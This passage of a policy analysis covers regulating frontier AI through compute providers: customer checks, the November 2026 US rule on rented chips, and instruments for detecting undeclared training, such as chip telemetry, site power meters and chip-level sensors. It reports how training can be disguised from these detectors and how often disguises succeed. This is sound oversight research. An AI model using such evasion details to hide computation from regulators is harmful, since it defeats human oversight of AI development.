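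Companies say that one national rule would be cheaper to follow. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, argued at a December debate that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This is a weak argument for overriding frontier safety laws, which small businesses rarely have to follow, though it may be true of state AI laws in general. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure comes mostly from its own assumptions about faster adoption of AI.

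Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while a state with a 24-hour deadline could keep it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. That could be difficult to decide if a state had a shorter deadline but smaller fines.

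The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, but by the end of November Trahan had still not released the full text of the revision. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

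Democrats will then control both houses. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). The new majority may prefer Trahan's revision, but some members are pressing for much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that surpasses human abilities and pause development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

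## Data-centre operators: licensed computing power and customer checks

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws rely on developers to report on themselves. But when a developer rents chips, the provider knows how many the developer uses and who pays for them. A government could therefore enforce a licence through compute providers, which, unlike auditors, can also switch the chips off. Governments already use banks in a similar way, by making them check their customers for money laundering.

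### A know-your-customer scheme for large orders

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these checks. The scheme would cover only customers using about as much computation as the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, had needed. At first that would have meant a handful of models.

Before supplying so much compute, a provider would identify the customer, its directors and anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask what the chips were for and whether the customer planned to rent them to anyone else. It would then watch for changes, since a customer that had said it was running a finished model might start training a new one.

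The provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Officials could order the provider to pause or end the service. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and penalise providers that deliberately ignored it.

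If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a customer renting 16,000 H100 chips would reach it after about 181 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come after about 90 and 145 days. After the second warning, the provider would have about five weeks to finish its checks, and would have to cut off the customer if it had not passed them by then. The checks would usually come much earlier, because a customer negotiates an order of this size with a sales team.

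This method would flag some customers unnecessarily. Developers also use rented chips for experiments, so their total may be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer that reached 10^26 FLOP might have trained a model with only a quarter of that. With so few customers near the threshold, officials could identify the false alarms by asking those customers.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

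In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and restrict access for any who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The table summarises what a provider can learn.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
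|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who the customer is |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a large job is probably training |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | The type of job and a closer estimate of its size |
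| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model learned from and which tests it took |

Billing records are the most useful of these because a customer can hardly alter them. From them, a provider can work out an upper limit on the size of any model the customer could have trained on those chips, even if it knows nothing else about the work. A provider can probably also tell large-scale training from running a finished model, although a customer could disguise its work by running it somewhat more slowly.

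But many licence conditions concern things the provider can't see, such as whether a developer left certain biological data out of training or ran a safety test before release. "Confidential computing" may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data, but it needs more development.

Suspending service is also an imprecise way to stop a dangerous model. A provider can easily close an account, but it can't single out one model without seeing the customer's code. It might have to shut down everything the customer runs, including services that hospitals or banks depend on. A licence could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep their frontier models on separate chips.

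Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records and reporting them. Providers could keep most records private until officials made a lawful request, but report large training runs without being asked. Regulators could use spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. If a developer said it had trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the developer's computing use was consistent with that claim.

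A law could also forbid providers from supplying compute above a threshold until the developer showed that it had notified the government or obtained approval. The provider would only need to confirm that a licence existed, as Chinese app stores do with filing numbers, and officials would still judge whether the training was safe. This division of work suits both sides because a cloud company has no special ability to predict what a model will do.

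### What happened when banks became gatekeepers

American banks have had to report suspicious customers and large cash transactions for decades. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks obeyed them. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money between days or accounts to avoid being reported, until Congress made that a crime.

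In the 2023 fiscal year, US financial institutions sent the Treasury about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, surveyed 19 large banks and reported in 2018 that law enforcement had followed up a median of 4% of their suspicious-activity reports. The true rate of use is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter rules and investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank. But banks have good reason to send too many reports, since they risk a penalty for failing to report and usually none for sending a useless report.

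Banks bear most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that US institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. The 2024 federal budget allotted $229 million to the Treasury unit that receives the reports, so by these figures US institutions spent nearly 180 times that amount. Because the government pays so little for the reports, it has a weak incentive to check whether it needs them all.

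Frontier AI should not produce such a flood of reports if the threshold stays high. Officials would deal with perhaps ten developers instead of millions of depositors, and could read every report themselves.

The lesson about penalties is more worrying, because a fine the size of the Bank of Boston's would be too small to deter a careless provider. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer with 16,000 chips would pay about $139 million over 181 days. If a tenth of that were profit, the provider would gain roughly $14 million by not checking the customer, and would still make money even if it were certain to be fined. A $100 million fine would deter it if regulators caught and punished more than one careless provider in seven.

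### Early American attempts to require checks

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify who was opening accounts, because hackers were renting servers for attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for the companies to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 to carry out both orders. Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks on domestic customers using frontier amounts of compute, since an American developer's model could be just as dangerous. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

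California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered domestic customers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify each customer that rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would also have had to keep their records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost. SB 53, which he signed a year later, omits these duties for operators.

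The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, came closer to licensing the data centres themselves. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. A data-centre company could instead have applied for a standing authorization, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. With a "universal" authorization, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could have built almost anywhere, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and those countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. A "national" authorization would have let other companies build in named places up to a set size.

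Both types of authorization came with reporting duties. An operator that misled officials would have risked losing the permission it needed for its next data centre. That risk might have deterred dishonesty better than a fine. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule and both authorizations in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

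### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States had restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, in a deal reportedly worth $100 million.

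On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. That limit, about a seventh of INF Tech's order, equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

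The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and later rents too many to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators already serving such companies on a significant scale must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, and that having applied for one is not enough. It adds that BIS has not defined "significant".

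Private companies do most of the checking. A chip supplier must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, which they would not have if only the operator were liable. Nvidia has reportedly said it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The operator has to look beyond its own customers, because the limit also counts compute that a customer uses to train a model for a restricted company or to provide such a company with a model.

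BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this, since it had previously treated remote use as outside export law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for new powers through the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

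BIS now says its rules have forbidden some of these arrangements since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim because the 2023 rule did not explicitly mention rented compute. WilmerHale describes a narrower version of the claim, in which the rule applied when, for example, a restricted company was the main user of a data centre's capacity. It adds that BIS wants violators to come forward. If officials reinterpret a rule years later, data-centre operators may turn away lawful customers too.

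The rule is poorly targeted as a safety measure. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the limit covers many companies far from the frontier. The rule also depends on where a company is based, as Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic depended on users' nationality. An operator in Malaysia may rent 50,000 chips to a French or American developer without asking about safety. Still, the rule has established a procedure for checking customers, and a licensing law could use the same procedure with different questions.

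### Making access to chips depend on compliance

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips to enforce safety rules. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. At first, developers would notify the government of large runs. Over time, they might have to submit a risk assessment beforehand and eventually obtain approval.

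Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how operators used their chips, and inspectors might later visit to check those reports. Officials could halt a run that broke the rules and punish both the operator and the developer if they shared the blame. Belfield would eventually apply the same principle to countries, barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips.

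The threat is credible because so few companies make the chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. If one or two of these companies refused to supply a developer, it could have no alternative supplier. A refusal would also hurt a developer that couldn't afford a large fine.

But a supplier can't take back chips it has already sold, so a developer that owned enough for its next run could ignore the threat until it needed more. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more compute, and accepts that the plan would be much less useful if algorithms improved enough to change that. A government would need to reserve the penalty for serious breaches, because officials who decide who may buy chips would have the same opportunities for favouritism as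 officials who decide who may release a model.

### Providers that depend on their customers or compete with them

A provider loses money whenever it turns a customer away, and a frontier developer may be one of its largest customers. Like the auditors hired by plants in Gujarat, it therefore has a motive to accept vague answers about who owns a company or what the company will use the chips for.

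Some providers have even closer ties to the developers they would monitor. Amazon supplies Anthropic and has invested in it, so it would lose both sales and investment value if Anthropic's licence were suspended. Amazon might still report problems, since its own researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. But a regulator should not count on this, and should compare providers' reports with other evidence, such as electricity use.

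Google has a conflict of interest because it rents chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. Billing records show how many chips a customer uses and when a large job begins and ends, which could help a competitor guess the size and release date of the next model. Regulators could require the staff who handle these records to work separately from the provider's AI researchers, or have providers send the data straight to the government.

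The loss of privacy is moderate if the rules cover only the largest customers. Chip-hours reveal little about any individual, and data protection law protects people more than companies. The checks on owners are more intrusive, since a provider might collect home addresses and identity numbers. More detailed monitoring of the machines could also expose trade secrets. Heim and colleagues recommend collecting only essential data, which is sensible but would make disguised training harder to detect.

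Acting quickly can also harm customers that have done nothing wrong. A provider could suspend a training run within minutes of an order, and a mistake might cost the developer millions of dollars. Orders to providers therefore need the same safeguards as emergency orders to developers, including written reasons and a quick appeal. Otherwise a government could shut down a developer through its supplier without having to justify the decision to the developer.

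### Customers that move abroad or own their chips

A developer could avoid American checks by renting from a foreign provider. Egan and Heim expected this to be difficult at first, because US technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres. They feared that, in the longer term, checks in one country alone would drive away customers who valued privacy and weaken American control over the market. They recommended common standards, modelled on the international body that coordinates anti-money-laundering rules.

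The November rule tries to address the problem by covering American chips wherever they are. Commerce has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule already seems to be affecting the market. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese developers may move their training back to China.

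That would leave American officials knowing less about Chinese training. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies for a similar reason. A provider can see how much compute a customer rents and can cut it off at any time, but nobody outside China can do that with chips inside the country. BIS will consider licences case by case, so it could approve some rentals on condition that the operator reports how much compute the customer uses. Officials would learn more this way than by refusing every application, although Chinese developers would also get compute they might otherwise lack.

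A developer can also split its work between providers so that none of them sees all of it. The providers would struggle to notice this without sharing information, and they would need clear guidance on antitrust law before sharing it.

Customer checks are weakest for companies that own their chips. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where no outside supplier can question them. Heim and colleagues say that such companies should not escape the rules by describing their use as internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that they keep the same records as a provider would. But those records would still be self-reported. To verify them, a government would need its own inspectors in the data centre, or some way to check from outside what the chips are doing.

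## Detecting undeclared training at a known data centre

Even when inspectors know where a company's data centre is, they cannot tell from the building what the chips are doing. The same chips can run a finished model for customers or train a new one without a licence. To detect undeclared training, inspectors therefore need some sign of it that the company cannot easily fake or hide.

### Why training leaves a trace

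To train a large model, a developer divides the work among thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange their results, update the weights and start again. This cycle repeats about once a second for weeks. The chips draw roughly 30% less power while they exchange results than while they calculate, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. The swings are large enough to worry power grid engineers.

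Inference looks different from training because customers send requests of different lengths at irregular times, so thousands of chips rarely speed up and slow down together. Training also requires the chips to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it. This brings the total computation to about three times that of running the model over the same text, and a developer can spread out the extra work but not avoid it.

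### Shavit's scheme of chip logs and inspections

Shavit (2023) first proposed catching undeclared training by monitoring chips, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run detailed enough to explain any snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

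*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the checks would work. For each snapshot of the model's weights, the chip would store a hash, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's training records. They could also repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted, to confirm that the recorded run produced those weights. A hash that the developer could not explain would be evidence of undeclared work.

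Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips and the company uses 2,000 of them, or 4%, for a hidden run. The probability that a random sample of n chips includes none of those 2,000 is about 0.96^n. If every chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot, a sample of 57 chips would catch the run 90% of the time, and a sample of 113 would catch it 99% of the time. The same sample sizes would work at a site ten times larger, as long as the hidden run still used 4% of the chips.

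No chip yet has the firmware the scheme needs, and Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient way to check training records to later research. The data centre's owner also has physical possession of the chips and might tamper with the logs. Researchers in 2026 tried the simpler task of detecting whether a chip or a site was training at all, using readings that existing equipment can provide.

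### Reading the chips' own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report how busy and hot they are, how fast they run, how much memory and power they use, and how much data they exchange with the rest of the computer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, could reveal training. The readings, known as telemetry, contain no weights, data or code, and collecting them does not slow the chip down.

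The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 data-centre chip. They trained models in 867 of the runs and tried to disguise the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The largest machines had eight chips.

They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. Each of its 400 trees applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, and the program combines their results to classify the chip as training or not. Many of the tests concern patterns over time, because the type of calculation alone does not reliably identify training. When the researchers tried 286 other set-ups on one type of chip, 35% had the same ratio of calculation to memory use as training.

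The program was right 98.2% of the time when given 30 seconds of readings. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It was more than 99% accurate on types of chip absent from its training data, as long as nobody had disguised the work.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to hide training and then retrained the program to recognise them. A version trained only on ordinary work missed one disguise completely, but once the program had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A regulator cannot count on having seen every disguise, so the researchers also tested the program on some that they had left out of its training.

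| What the program had to classify | Correct |
|---|---|
| All work, ordinary and disguised | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 92.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program | 43% to 87% |
| Unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |

The last result is the most relevant to licensing, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and the traffic between them gives the program more to recognise. However, nobody has tested the program on more than one machine at a time. The third result suggests that regulators should keep their detection software secret and update it often.

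The main weakness is that software on the data centre's own computers collects the readings. A cloud provider can use the readings to monitor a customer, because the customer does not control that software. This would help providers meet the duty to report large training runs. But a company that trains in its own data centre could send the government false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say chips would need sensors that the owner cannot tamper with, a secure signature on every reading and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

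### Measuring power from outside

A government could avoid relying on the chips by putting its own meter on the power cable that supplies the site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea in simulation, because companies keep detailed measurements of whole data centres private. Their simulated site had one large job that used 90% of the computing power and eight small training jobs that shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference. The researchers based the power pattern for training on published measurements. They found no comparable model for inference, so they built their own and deliberately made it noisy.

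The rhythm of training is not perfectly steady. One overheated chip can slow all the others, and the rhythm may speed up again an hour later. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and astronomy that can follow a changing signal. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a rhythm that continues from one piece to the next, allowing small changes in frequency but penalising large jumps. Power use also varies a lot during inference, but without a lasting rhythm.

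When set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, the alarm detected at least 96% of training that nobody had tried to hide. The meter can be fairly basic, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings across the eight. In 43 of those settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of training periods. The best disguise they found, a variation on one of the eight, hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, and the disguise has to work throughout. When the detector combined evidence from successive periods, it caught 44% of runs using this disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Combining the evidence also reduced false alarms to about 0.1% per site per day. Most of the 13% of runs still undetected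 after a day would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued.

Hiding the training also took much more compute. In tests with a small model, the best disguise required 93% more to reach the same result. A less effective one required 267% more, and the detector still caught every such run within six hours. The extra compute costs money, which reduces g, the gain from breaking the rule, in the deterrence inequality. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $200 million from an unlicensed model and faces a $1 billion fine. If the training costs $100 million, hiding it adds $93 million and cuts the gain to $107 million. The authority would then need to catch and fine about one offender in nine instead of one in five. The test model had only 30 million parameters, so nobody knows whether hiding a frontier model's training would require a similar increase in compute.

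### What a power meter cannot tell an inspector

The method detects training by its rhythm, but other activity can have the same rhythm. In a separate test, the researchers simulated five kinds of activity that produced no trained model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's power controls switching on and off. Their software classified each kind as training at least 97% of the time. An honest company that processes documents in regular batches could therefore trigger a false alarm every day.

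Some sites also have equipment that smooths their power use to protect the grid, and this could remove the rhythm before it reached the meter. Inspectors would then need another meter between that equipment and the chips.

A meter that recognises training also does not reveal how large the run is. Licensing laws usually apply only above a compute threshold, so many sites would be allowed to train small models. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the computation that an operator could have hidden within a given power reading. They admit that the limit is weak if the operator is trying to cheat. If inspectors can account for only 80% of the power used by a site that draws 115 megawatts, the other 23 megawatts would be enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in about 180 days. The limit becomes much tighter if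 inspectors can repeat the company's declared work and measure how much power it needs.

### Probes on individual chips

An inspector can learn more by measuring closer to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

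They also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. They tested the software on each method after training it without examples of that method. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the methods, but only 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so these measurements on a real chip support the simulation's finding that hiding training makes it less efficient.

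The operator cannot falsify this sensor's readings through software, but inspectors need access to the inside of the machines and would probably have to monitor the site continuously. At a site with tens of thousands of chips, they could realistically attach sensors only to a sample.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records a chip's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared. Software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. Because the software looks for departures from the declared work rather than for training itself, it does not need examples of every way to disguise training. On one H200, it detected all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds.

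The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. The false alarm rate at a busy data centre could therefore be much higher. The method also needs a recording of every type of declared work. Kimpson used a single small model, while a commercial site may run hundreds.

The recordings must contain only declared work. If the operator was already training a model when the inspector made them, the software may treat training as normal and give no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and periodically test the monitor with known training runs. A licensing law would suit this method well because it could require operators to declare all their work, making any undeclared work a breach even if it was not training.

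### Which hardware is ready

Governments could also require chip makers to build monitoring into the chips. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms and graded how ready each one was in April 2026.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, recognising training when the operator cooperates, inspections of data centres |
| Needs some engineering | Recognising disguised training, checking where a chip is, a national register of chips |
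| Needs research | Chips that count their own computation, proof of how a company trained a model, chips that stop without a valid licence |
| Speculative | Training that cannot start until several governments approve it electronically |

The mechanisms that would help most with enforcement are among the least ready. A chip that reliably counted its own computation would let inspectors check compliance with a threshold directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner may be able to alter them. H100s can also produce signed evidence about the work they are doing, but not yet for work spread over many chips, such as frontier training.

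Chips that needed a valid licence to run would make the law nearly self-enforcing. The authority would issue a temporary electronic licence, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence expired. One design would cut the chip to 1% of its normal speed. But whoever issued the licences could shut down data centres in other countries, and few governments would accept a foreign authority having that power.

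Checking a chip's location is more practical. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would help inspectors confirm that registered chips were still at the declared site, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

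By one estimate in the review, chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop the new chip features, and owners would need another four years to replace enough of their old chips. If work began in January 2027, the features would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year in the meantime, it would fall at least 45-fold, and a threshold set today would miss many capable models.

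No chip will be completely secure against its owner. Ansari expects commercial companies mostly to attack the software, which existing security features can make difficult. Criminal groups with more money might physically tamper with some chips. A government could take individual chips apart in a laboratory but could hardly do that to thousands of them, so the greater danger is that it would compromise the chips' design or manufacture. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, as the seals on nuclear equipment do, though someone would still have to inspect them.

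### How many alarms would be false?

Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues provided one, but only from simulation. Even a low rate produces many false alarms if inspectors monitor many sites and violations are rare.

Suppose a government puts meters on 200 data centres, and the operators of two of those centres each hide one training run during the year, using the best disguise the researchers found.

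| | Separate test every five minutes | Combined test every day |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a year | 21 million | 73,000 |
| False-alarm rate per test | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms a year | 210,000 | 73 |

No office could investigate 210,000 alarms, so the government would use the daily test. With an 87% chance of catching each hidden run, it could expect to find 1.7 of the two on average. Counting each run once, it would receive about 75 alarms a year, 98% of them false. An alarm would therefore justify asking questions, but it would be very weak grounds for a fine. Kimpson compares this with nuclear safeguards, under which an unexpected reading starts an inquiry and does not by itself mean that a country has cheated.

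This workload is manageable. If a technical analyst spent two days on each alarm, asking the operator what was running and comparing the answer with its job records and licence, 75 alarms a year would take 150 working days, less than one full-time job. If one alarm in ten remained unexplained, public inspectors would have to make seven or eight visits a year.

However, the 0.1% rate covers only random variation in the kind of inference that the researchers simulated. If ten of the 200 sites regularly ran legitimate work with a rhythm like that of training, they could add 3,650 alarms a year, and the office would need more than 30 analysts at the same pace. Inspectors could prevent most of these alarms by recording each site's normal work in advance. They would have to keep the records secret and up to date, or a dishonest operator could make its training resemble the recorded work.

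Telemetry from individual chips would produce even more alarms. At a 3.06% false-alarm rate, a site with 16,000 chips and no training would have about 490 wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator would have to look for large groups of connected chips flagged together for hours. Such a group could still be a false alarm if all the chips were running the same unusual program, because the detection software would probably misclassify them all.

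### Who should install, read and act on each instrument

A company that wants to hide training should not control the instruments that would reveal it. The table shows one way companies and officials could divide the work.

| Instrument | Who installs it | Who reads it | Who acts on it | Does it work if the data centre's owner is dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Provider reports the customer, officials investigate | No, but it can catch a dishonest customer |
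| Power meter for the site | Government inspectors | Regulator or a private body working for it | Government inspectors | Probably, but researchers have tested it only in simulation |
| Sensor on a chip's power cable | Government inspectors | Regulator or a private body working for it | Government inspectors | Yes, in tests on one chip |
| Snapshots saved by the chip | Chip maker | Government inspectors | Regulator | Only if inspectors can detect tampering |

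A private body could do much of the technical work. It could maintain the detection software, watch the readings and make the first inquiries. The regulator should choose and pay it, to avoid the conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had.

Officials would need legal powers to enter a data centre, attach sensors or order the owner to stop a training run, which a private body normally could not do without the owner's consent. Under a system that licensed data centres, such as the one Smith described, the government could require operators to keep a sealed meter installed and let officials enter as conditions of the licence. Removing the meter would then break the law, and the regulator would not have to prove that the operator had trained anything.

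Power readings, like billing records, could show a competitor when a company began training its next model, so the law should bar whoever reads them from sharing them with other developers. But the readings contain no customer data or model weights, so a meter is much less intrusive than an inspector who copies files.

It would probably be cheapest to meter every large site all the time and use sensors on individual chips only where an alarm remained unexplained. Combining instruments also makes training harder to hide. When Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a power meter that cost little more than an ordinary plug, they noticed that some ways of disguising the workload made the computer's main processor work much harder. The extra power use did not appear in the graphics chip's own readings, but the meter at the wall recorded it.

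## Finding hidden sites and training spread across many sites

Power meters and sensors help only at data centres that inspectors know about. A developer trying to avoid a licence could train its model at an undeclared site or spread the training across many small sites.

### How to find a large data centre

A site big enough for frontier training is very hard to hide. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that by 2025 the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 homes use. The operator must get land, planning permission, transformers and a grid connection, which leaves records with local officials, the electricity company and suppliers. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Ansari adds that infrared cameras can detect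 the heat itself.

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of frontier data centres. Its analysts estimate a site's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and compare the result with building permits and company announcements. The power capacity gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips. A regulator could do better, because it could also demand records from the electricity company.

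Purchase records can also help inspectors find hidden sites. Ansari cites research that used ordinary customs data to identify the countries through which chips reach restricted buyers. If chips were flowing into a region without explanation, inspectors would know to search there.

These methods work well for sites of tens of megawatts and poorly for small ones. A site with 800 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year on about 1.1 megawatts. Many factories and cold stores use that much, so an analyst would have to rule out thousands of ordinary buildings. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts. A room with 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, the same as 18 American homes, and inspectors would have almost no chance of finding it from its heat or its electricity bill.

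### How to train a model without one large site

Until recently, small sites were little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results so often. Connections inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times as much as a home internet connection. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication. It works in four steps:

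1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends out a compressed record of how its weights have changed.
4. The sites average these changes, update their copies and begin again.

Kryś and colleagues report that these methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. Newer versions let chips keep working while data travels, and can also combine different types of chip and keep running if a site fails.

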